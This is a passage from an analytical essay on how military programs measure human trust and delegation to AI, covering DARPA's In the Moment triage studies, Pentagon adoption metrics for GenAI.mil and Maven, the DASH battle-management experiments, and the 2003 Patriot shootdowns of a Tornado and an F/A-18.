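Cohn and colleagues report that alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of SoarTech's two attributes in a trial run with 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses. The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added a standard injury-severity score for each casualty and showed participants the options the algorithm had rejected. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute concerned with saving the most lives, but results for the quality-of-life attribute remained weak or inconsistent.

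After seeing those results, the team developed a new way to measure attributes, based on how a larger group of people had answered the same questions. When they rescored the study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, because experts no longer assign a fixed value to each answer. But researchers who try several ways of scoring the same data are more likely to find a link by chance, so the rescored result needed confirmation with new participants.

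A separate pilot study used a simpler definition of alignment. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 civilians without medical training, most of them through Reddit. Participants made triage choices in writing, then saw a fictional decision-maker face a similar scenario and make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one. They rated their trust in the decision-maker on a five-point scale. One group saw an explanation of each decision, another could reveal it by pressing a button, and a third got none.

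When a decision-maker agreed with a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were multiplied by 1.87. If 40% of people would have given a high rating to a decision-maker who disagreed with them, about 55% would give one to a decision-maker who agreed. The ratings may overstate the effect on trust, because the survey's statements covered both how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how well its approach matched the participant's own. Someone who noticed the agreement could give a higher rating without feeling any more trust.

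Smith and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that explanations helped mainly people who already agreed with the decision. Among participants who disagreed, the odds of a higher trust rating were 36% lower with no explanation than with one behind a button, compared with only about 10% lower among those who agreed. If anything, explanations mattered more to people who disagreed, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also found "no clear support" for their hypothesis that agreement and explanations add to each other. The study provides better evidence that people trust those who agree with them than it does about explanations.

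The results closest to DARPA's targets come from CACI's evaluation team. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They used four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far someone prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
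- affiliation focus, or how far someone prioritizes patients by their connection to the person's own military unit;
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous;
- search or stay, or how far someone prioritizes looking for more casualties over treating the current ones.

The team first assessed each participant's attributes. They then picked two of the profiles they could tune the AI to: the one most like the participant and the one least like them. Participants saw decisions from an aligned, a baseline and a misaligned AI, and rated their trust in each.

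When participants had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which equals the higher of the two Phase 2 figures. The analysis covers 256 observations, four per person. Even if each person's four choices counted as only one, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the preference.

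The team also found that the preference grew with alignment. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned algorithm by 2.75 (the odds ratio), enough to raise an even chance to 73%. The importance of that increase depends on how much of the alignment scale one unit covers. This finding is separate from the 85%, which corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1.

The link between alignment and rated trust was much weaker. The correlation was .22 when the AI was aligned on a single attribute and .23 when it was aligned on several, so alignment is associated with only about 5% of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). The rest reflects other factors, such as how generously each person uses a rating scale and how medically sound they found the decisions.

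The correlations are also below the 0.3 that DARPA wanted in Phase 1. The comparison is inexact because DARPA specified an intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in level and spread as disagreement and is therefore usually lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data. So the result probably missed the Phase 1 target, and it was well short of 0.5.

Other work from this line of research has gone through academic review. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a short paper presented at an engineering conference in May 2025. That October, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. Its title is the program's main finding, and its abstract opens with the premise that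 expert decision-makers will disagree about medical triage. Several experiments using different attributes and populations now support the finding, but the strength of the effect and its implications for delegation remain in doubt.

### What does an 85% preference show?

The result shows that the researchers measured something real. They built a profile from people's answers to a set of questions and used it to produce decisions that the same people preferred to the baseline's. If the attributes had been arbitrary or the tuning had failed, the preference would have been close to 50%.

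A forced choice records which option people prefer, but not by how much. If every participant rated their trust in the aligned algorithm at 3.6 out of 5 and in the baseline at 3.4, all of them might choose the aligned one, and the program would record a preference of 100%. A strong preference can therefore occur alongside a weak correlation. The figure also depends on the baseline, since a worse baseline makes the same aligned algorithm look more attractive.

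The 85% figure comes from participants' choices between two algorithms. McVay and colleagues describe no option to keep the decision, so a medic who would never let software decide who gets treated still had to pick one. If 85 of 100 medics prefer the aligned algorithm, the measured delegation preference is 85%, whether 95 of the 100 or only five would be willing to hand over the decision at all.

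SoarTech's studies came closer to measuring actual delegation, because participants also rated how willing they would be to delegate future decisions to each decision-maker. Cohn and colleagues analyze whether alignment predicts those ratings. Their analysis does not show how many participants would have delegated a real decision, and no real patients were at stake in the experiments.

CACI's comparison also left out the human expert from the 2022 design. All three decision-makers were algorithms, so the result can't show whether medics would choose the aligned algorithm over a colleague.

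Blinding is useful because it keeps prejudice for or against machines from distorting the comparison. But a medic in the field would know that a machine was deciding, so a preference measured in a blinded test may not hold in real use. Smith and colleagues cite one study that found people averse to machines making life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, partly because they thought the AI was less likely to act in its own interest.

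Someone's preference for software that decides as they would is a reason to delegate only if their own judgment is good. The Defense Sciences Office gives the example of a small unit with little medical training, where the algorithm would copy highly experienced experts. A soldier in that unit might well prefer an algorithm that repeats a beginner's mistakes, and that preference would count as a success in a test that aligns software with each participant. The test better suits the office's other example, in which a hospital commander with surgical training tunes an algorithm to their own judgment before delegating decisions to it.

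Even a perfect match in values would not be enough to decide whether to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. In a particular context, delegating to an agent with noticeably different values can be best if it knows more or can do more. For example, a medic might reasonably leave triage to software that weighs risks a little differently but is much better at detecting internal bleeding. The delegation score would not directly credit that software for its better diagnoses.

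DARPA deliberately left accuracy out of the score. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasts the program's interest in human attributes with the AI community's usual focus on technical performance, such as error rates. Excluding accuracy makes sense for choices where two competent surgeons would agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Real triage also requires getting the facts right, so an algorithm would need to pass separate tests of medical competence before a high delegation score meant much.

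### Unit loyalty, blame and the Geneva Convention

Two of the four attributes in the 64-person experiment involve reasons that medics may not legally use to decide whom to treat first. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (*Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded*, 1949) allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarizes the rule as authorizing priority for medical reasons, not nationality.

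Suppose a medic has two patients, a soldier from their own unit with a broken arm and an enemy prisoner who is bleeding heavily. Under Article 12, the prisoner comes first. A medic with a strong affiliation focus might treat the comrade first, and an algorithm aligned with that medic would do the same. It would get a higher alignment score than an algorithm that followed the Convention. The same could happen with merit focus if the prisoner had been hurt by a bomb he was planting.

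The other two attributes don't raise this problem in the same way. A medic's concern for their own safety, or their readiness to search for more casualties, affects how much care they can give and to whom, but neither involves ranking patients by who they are. Trying to save the most lives is also a medical aim, although it can conflict with treating the worst injured first. So the objection applies to particular attributes and does not rule out aligning software with human decision-makers.

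Studying a bias also doesn't mean endorsing it. If medics do favor their own units, the armed forces have good reason to find out, and the researchers' method can tune an algorithm away from favoritism as easily as toward it. The problem arises when a program counts people's preference for software that shares their biases as a success. Matching the algorithm to a medic with a strong affiliation focus will then tend to make its choices more unlawful, and the delegation score will rise as the match improves.

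The example from Ravichandran and colleagues shows that a tuned model can let blame override medical urgency, although the Geneva Convention does not govern a street crime. The thief had the worse injuries, but tuning the model to moral desert moved him to second place. One possible defense is that these attributes should matter only when patients have equal medical need and medicine alone can't decide between them. Some of the program's scenarios fit this description, unlike the thief example. In one from Hu and colleagues, an ambulance crew has already loaded an armed robber when they learn that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition, and they have room for only one patient.

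DARPA would mainly reply that experts disagree in these cases and no ground truth exists. This is persuasive for some choices, such as whether to accept a small risk of losing everyone for a better chance of saving most. No medical fact settles that choice, and reasonable surgeons may differ. But disagreement does not make every answer acceptable. If half of a group of medics would treat their own comrades before a more urgent enemy casualty, the law still supports the other half. That decision has a right answer, at least legally, and researchers could score responses against it.

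The program's delegation target also covers only part of its stated goal. Turek describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust", and DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust without being "foolish to do so". The target measures people's willingness to trust the software, but determining whether that trust is foolish would require other evidence.

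Cohn and colleagues, who are researchers in the program, warn that software tuned to a medic who cares strongly about quality of life might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. They argue that military doctrine or ethics should set limits on personalization. In its solicitation, DARPA also assigned the policy team to design a certification process for triage algorithms and advise the developers on policy and rules of engagement.

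Such limits could work if developers removed unlawful options before tuning the algorithm to anyone's preferences, but they could also lower the delegation score. An algorithm that always treated the most urgent patient first would sometimes disagree with a medic who favored their own unit, and that medic might prefer an algorithm without the limit. A program that adopted both the limit and the delegation target would need to decide in advance which takes precedence.

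### From triage to "super intelligence" and cyber defense

According to DARPA's current page, the program studies the alignment of "super intelligence" to individual humans and how this affects their willingness to delegate. One of its listed goals is to develop a theory that predicts delegation across domains. The published experiments used much less capable software, including small open models such as Mistral 7B, so they provide little direct evidence about people's willingness to delegate to a system far more capable than themselves.

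The difference matters because participants judged algorithms largely by comparing the algorithms' choices with what they themselves would have done. This works tolerably when the person and the machine can assess a situation about equally well. A far more capable system would often choose differently because it had detected something the person had missed, and the person might struggle to tell such a choice from a mistake or a difference in values. People might then reject the system when it was most useful, or accept it because it had learned to choose as they would.

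According to Kitware, Phase 2 began in April 2025 and extends the program beyond medicine to cybersecurity, with the aim of letting people delegate decisions to AI with the human off the loop. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes trade-offs there between confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping systems running). If an intruder enters a hospital's network, for instance, disconnecting the servers may protect patients' records from theft but leave doctors unable to read them.

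People can reasonably disagree about that trade-off, so attributes may be useful here too. But cyber defense also produces results that researchers can check, such as whether the intruder got the data and how long the servers were down. Kitware is already testing autonomous defense agents in realistic simulations, which can run the same attack repeatedly against different defenders. The program could therefore test whether people are more willing to delegate to the agents that protect the network better.

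## How did use and speed become measures of success across the US military?

In the Moment measures delegation in experiments with a few dozen medics. For the AI that American troops and staff already use, the Pentagon more often publishes figures on speed and adoption, such as the number of users or AI agents. Neither type of figure is enough by itself to show that people make better decisions. In January 2026, the Pentagon made usage one of the main criteria for funding its AI projects.

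### The January 2026 strategy

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He also announced seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million staff and troops access to commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

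Hegseth told officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Cycle time is the time it takes to complete one round of a process, such as planning a strike or updating software. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, had to design four kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Deployment velocity, or how fast tools reach their users | Monthly reports on the seven projects |
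| Operational cycle time | Monthly reports on the seven projects |
| Use of AI systems | Main basis for future funding and for retiring tools |
| Mission impact | Main basis for future funding and for retiring tools |

Mission impact could include the quality of decisions, but Hegseth did not define the term or say how much it should count relative to use. The funding rule could reward appropriate reliance if the CDAO defined mission impact as the share of targets that analysts identify correctly, but it would reward only volume if the CDAO defined it as hours saved or targets struck.

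The Pentagon's cost-assessment director reviews exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy, and may adjust their funding. This gives planners a reason to include AI whether or not it helps. They can have good reasons to leave it out, such as practicing for when an enemy has jammed the network, or measuring how well a unit performs without AI to see what AI adds. Planners could still explain these reasons, since a review need not end in a cut.

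Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Quick updates would give troops more capable software but leave little time for military testing. They also make it harder for analysts to judge how far to trust the software, because a new version may make different mistakes from the ones they have learned to expect.

### The case for accepting "imperfect alignment"

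In Hegseth's view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's goals and behavior match what people intend. That meaning is broader than what the triage program's alignment score measures.

His main reason was that military AI is a race. He argued that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using old ones would fall behind, and that America's lead in computing, capital and combat data is worth little if its troops can't use it. He also said that small competing teams learn faster by giving operators tools and collecting feedback within days. He listed testing and certification policies among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

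Feedback from users works well when mistakes are visible and do little harm, but less well when they are rare, irreversible or undetected, as when a strike hits the wrong building and no one investigates. Hegseth did not estimate either of the two risks he compared, and he applied the same judgment to office software and to targeting.

Whether testing a tool is worth the delay depends partly on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose a hypothetical tool improves 50 decisions a month and spoils 10, and six months of testing would reduce the spoiled decisions to five. If a spoiled decision does as much harm as an improved one does good, waiting six months loses 240 net improvements, which the tested tool would take four years to make up. If a spoiled decision does eight times as much harm, the untested tool does net harm every month (50 − 80 = −30), while the tested one does net good (50 − 40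 = 10). Drafting job descriptions is probably closer to the equal-harm case, and targeting may be closer to the other, although slow targeting can also lead to deaths.

### GenAI.mil's two million users

The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI of any kind when the second Trump administration began, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. On his account, the 80,000 were not GenAI.mil users, and the growth to 1.5 million took more than a year. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes the growth as taking six months.

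Later counts also differ in what they measure. In May 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported 1.5 million AI users across the department but at least 1.3 million on GenAI.mil. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform had almost 1.7 million users by early July. On September 22, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the latest figure, which covers a single week.

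Mazol's total was probably out of date, because a platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. His estimate of half a million near-daily users also casts doubt on whether the 1.5 million users in June were "daily" users, as The Next Web described them. Even so, at least half the workforce has tried the platform, and a large minority seems to find it useful enough to keep using it.

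Much less is known about the quality of the platform's output. As of June 2026, the Pentagon had published no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessments of quality, according to The Next Web. The main public claim about results is that the platform saves time. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that reports to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time now take five, because staff load the source documents into the AI and have it write a draft. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes Michael as encouraging the platform's use.

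Using AI for these reports could be an excellent decision, because staff could spend another 100 hours checking each one and still save 95 hours. It is unclear whether the five hours include any checking. Congress relies on these reports to oversee the military and catch its mistakes, so an unnoticed error in one could mislead lawmakers.

The Pentagon has also counted AI agents. Staff built more than 100,000 in under five weeks, for tasks such as drafting after-action reports and reviewing images. This figure does not show how many are still in use or whether they work. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in September that putting AI into everything "scares" him, mainly because the department lacks the computing capacity. A measure that rewards only more use would encourage people to use that limited capacity on tasks that don't need it.

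### Using a machine without delegating to it

A count of users is weaker evidence of delegation than In the Moment's score, which at least records which decision-maker people say they would delegate to. Suppose three officers each ask GenAI.mil to summarize an intelligence report. The first checks every line against the original, the second finds a mistake and throws the summary away, and the third forwards it unread. All three count as users, but only the third left the judgment to the AI. Two million users could therefore mean a great deal of delegation or almost none.

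Measures of speed can make this worse, because checking takes time. An officer who forwards an AI summary unread has the shortest cycle time, while one who checks a summary and discards it as bad may have no finished product to count. If managers reward both use and speed, they favor officers who use AI without checking its output.

### Maven: fewer people, more targets

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources. AI marks possible targets for analysts to review, and the software can suggest which aircraft or weapon to use. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. In September 2026, Mazol said it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

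The number of Maven accounts may soon become a less meaningful measure of success. On October 1, the Marine Corps extended Maven licenses to all levels of the units covered and told those units to give accounts to authorized personnel, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Wider access may be useful, but an order to hand out accounts raises their number whether or not anyone finds the software helpful.

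The best-known claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later said that the small team could "match and even exceed" the older one (Breaking Defense, 2025).

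Probasco based the study on interviews and on watching an exercise, and left out operational details because the system was in use. Outsiders therefore can't tell what "performance" covered. The corps also developed Maven in exercises, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. The claim is good evidence that software can replace much of the work of collecting and passing on data, but weaker evidence that 20 people would judge targets as well as 2,000 did.

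Officials have since cited results from the 2026 war with Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Stanley said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and called this "using AI at scale". These figures don't include the share of targets that were correctly identified or the number of civilians the strikes harmed.

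The little public evidence on accuracy is older. In earlier tests, Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. The software has probably improved since. Even less accurate software can be worth using if it examines many more images. At these rates, analysts with time to look at 100 images that each contain a target will find 84 targets. Software that looks at 1,000 such images will find 600, and analysts can then check what it flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the software flags something harmless and whether analysts have time to catch those errors.

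CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigor. This is plausible because, according to Project Maven's founder, Drew Cukor, analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. If software does the gathering, analysts could spend longer on each target and still finish sooner. But commanders could also use the time saved to process more targets.

Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people divided the decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious mistake, but it is little time to work out who is inside a building. Counting dismissals is sensible because it gives people credit for rejecting bad targets.

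### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 that measured the quality of AI-generated plans as well as their speed. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first took place in Las Vegas in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Software developers had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

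The main results come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and Henley's Air Force article on the third experiment, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Experiment | Speed of software | Speed of people alone | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
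| DASH-1 | Sevenfold speedup | Baseline | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Officially "on par" with people, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH-3 | Plans in under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

In DASH-2, the software had to match weapons to targets. It produced plans about 400 times faster than people did, but this figure includes plans that would fail. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He concluded that a human would still need to check the plans. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this caution with the enthusiasm of the official press release.

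The release also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent three minutes on each problem would have 0.6 seconds to consider each solution. The software could instead rank the solutions and show only the best three, but people would then have delegated the rejection of the other 297. Generating more than a handful of options helps only if the ranking is good.

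DASH-3 produced the most impressive result, because the best tool was faster than the human planners and more often right. But Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the planners worked under difficult conditions. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organizers deliberately put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written material for its software. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

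The comparison is also between the best tool and people's overall performance. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average team, or the best with the best. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures manually. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence about errors like the one Claude described in DASH-2.

These problems don't erase a gap of 49 percentage points. Real battles are also stressful and unfamiliar, which gives an advantage to software that retains every page of a briefing. But the published figures measure the quality of the machine's plans, while the outcome of a battle would depend on which plan a person chose. A planner who picked at random from the best tool's output would choose an unworkable plan 3% of the time. A careful planner might do better, and one who spoiled good plans by changing them would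 do worse.

Henley also reports planners' growing trust as a success. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was skeptical at first, said some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her trust seems well calibrated, since she treated the plans as a starting point. Another planner whose trust rose just as much could have approved the plans unchanged.

### When is it useful to count users?

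There is a good case for measuring adoption, because even an accurate tool is useless if nobody uses it. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. A slow rollout of software that could have searched that video would have done harm, but the harm would have been hard to see because nobody knew what the footage contained.

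Low use can also reveal problems unrelated to the software's quality, which officials would miss if they measured only accuracy. Michael blamed the department's low early use of generative AI on confusion about where to find the tools and what the rules allowed.

Software also improves through use. The 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in regular exercises, with a new round of development every 90 days. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm worked less well as the weather changed and then helped its developers fix it. In a 2026 report on other military uses of such software, CSET recommends deploying it in command centers during real operations, partly to build a group of experienced users. CSET suggests that AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions, and finds that the main obstacle is access to data scattered across slides and spreadsheets.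 Counting the units that have shared their data would be a reasonable way to measure progress on that problem.

Counts of use are most informative when people are free to stop. If analysts can choose among tools and keep returning to one, it probably saves them effort, though it may not improve their decisions. Hegseth hoped such counts would let "market dynamics" guide funding. But he also threatened the budgets of exercises that don't use AI, which makes the counts less informative because people may use AI to protect their funding.

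Michael Kurilla, the general who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by how efficiently the corps could target rather than by whether they met software milestones. This left them free to change the software when something didn't work. Targeting efficiency is a better measure than the number of users because it concerns the job itself, as long as "efficiency" includes hitting the right targets.

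### Adoption alongside assurance

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four aims are faster adoption of AI, adaptation of commercial and open-source models, assurance, and accountability. For assurance, AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. For accountability, commanders and agency heads must answer for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when their organizations use AI.

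Readers have disagreed about its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes a more cautious stance than the administration's earlier one. The text supports both readings, because Trump blames previous administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy but also requires the kind of testing that Hegseth had listed among the possible blockers.

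Trump gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Some of those methods may stay classified. He also ordered an update of the department's directive on autonomous weapons. Companies that repeatedly act against the four aims can lose their contracts. However, NSPM-11 does not tie a project's funding to its test results or repeal Hegseth's rule tying funding to use and mission impact.

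The assurance requirements also concern the machine more than the person using it. Software that passed every reliability test could still cause a disaster if its operators approved the few mistakes it made. NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing calibrated trust by requiring a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. Such training could help people decide when to rely on a machine, but the directive does not require anyone to measure whether it does.

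## What happened when weapon crews relied on automation?

Armed forces have used software to help identify and fire on targets since the 1980s, and official inquiries into their worst mistakes describe how crews relied on it in combat. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because the Army had taught crews to trust the system. By contrast, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after reporting that it was descending, while their equipment correctly showed it climbing.

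### The Tornado

Patriot is the Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects and its software classifies them. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks that much automation was reasonable for Safeguard's mission. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley says the Army left the war overconfident in Patriot and then reduced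 its crews' training and experience.

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They queried it with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide what to do, and they fired.

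The RAF's investigators found eight contributing factors. The Tornado's descent met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered types from all over the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that didn't trigger a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air.

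The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little about false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

Automation bias describes this crew only in part, because they did look for more evidence, and it supported the machine's classification. But Patriot's software already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were in effect using the same evidence twice. Waiting would have been better in hindsight, but people who believe a missile is about to hit them have a good reason not to wait. There is a stronger case that the Army over-relied on Patriot, since it taught crews to trust a classification that the Army had not adapted to Iraq.

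Investigators agree on what happened but differ on how to divide the blame. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* blames automation more, arguing that its speed was probably enough to cause the loss, although other systems might have prevented it. The RAF's investigators concluded that one encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot, so automation was at most one of two necessary causes.

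### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired.

On April 2, this safeguard failed. According to Hawley, radar interference created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

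Central Command gave a different account of the track. It said that the battery and the air-defense coordination center both mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Hawley's version has some independent support. In another report in the database, Robert Riggs, a journalist embedded with a Patriot battery, describes operators seeing ballistic missiles on their screens that sometimes did not exist. His account makes a phantom track plausible but doesn't prove that one caused this shootdown.

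If Hawley is right, the tactical director who gave the order that led to the launch either did not know or did not remember what Patriot would do once its launchers were ready. That is not automation bias, because the director was not accepting a recommendation to fire. More skepticism about the missile track might have helped, but so would a display that made the consequences of the order obvious. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

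### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq "a substantial success". Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight of the engagements as definite successes and the ninth as probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

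How reliable Patriot seems depends on whether errors are counted per engagement or per flight. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Measured against 41,000 flights, the same two shootdowns are one error in 20,500, which makes the system seem nearly perfect. The rate per engagement matters more to a crew about to fire, because they need to know how likely a reported missile is to be a real one. Even that rate leaves out any false tracks that crews noticed and ignored.

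The board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also reported that the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that no one had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries also received too little information from other air defenses. Because of these two problems, even more skeptical operators would have had few ways to check their suspicions.

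Hawley puts more emphasis on training. In his view, any automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its mode. He also found that the Army had come to judge crews' readiness by how well they performed rote drills. A crew could therefore look ready for combat without having shown that it could recognize the machine's mistakes.

Other writers blame decisions made before the weapons reached their crews. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns to flaws in how the military acquires and develops software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that brittle or opaque weapons are a design problem rather than an operator problem, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The Patriot evidence supports much of this. The system's automatic mode gave operators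 few points at which to influence a decision, and even vigilant operators could not have tightened the criteria it used to classify a target as an anti-radiation missile. But the Army could have taught crews about false alarms without changing any software.

A survey of Patriot crews on the day before the Tornado's loss would probably have found high trust, and a record of the modes in use would have shown extensive delegation. A program that aimed for either would have counted this as success. By the day before the F/A-18's loss, the standby order had reduced delegation, so the same program would have recorded a setback. Neither result would have revealed the remaining danger that a commander might not know what would happen when the launchers came back to ready.

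Commanders then reduced reliance much further. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific authorization. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get it, and Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. This was disuse, the opposite failure, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who insisted on approving every shot.

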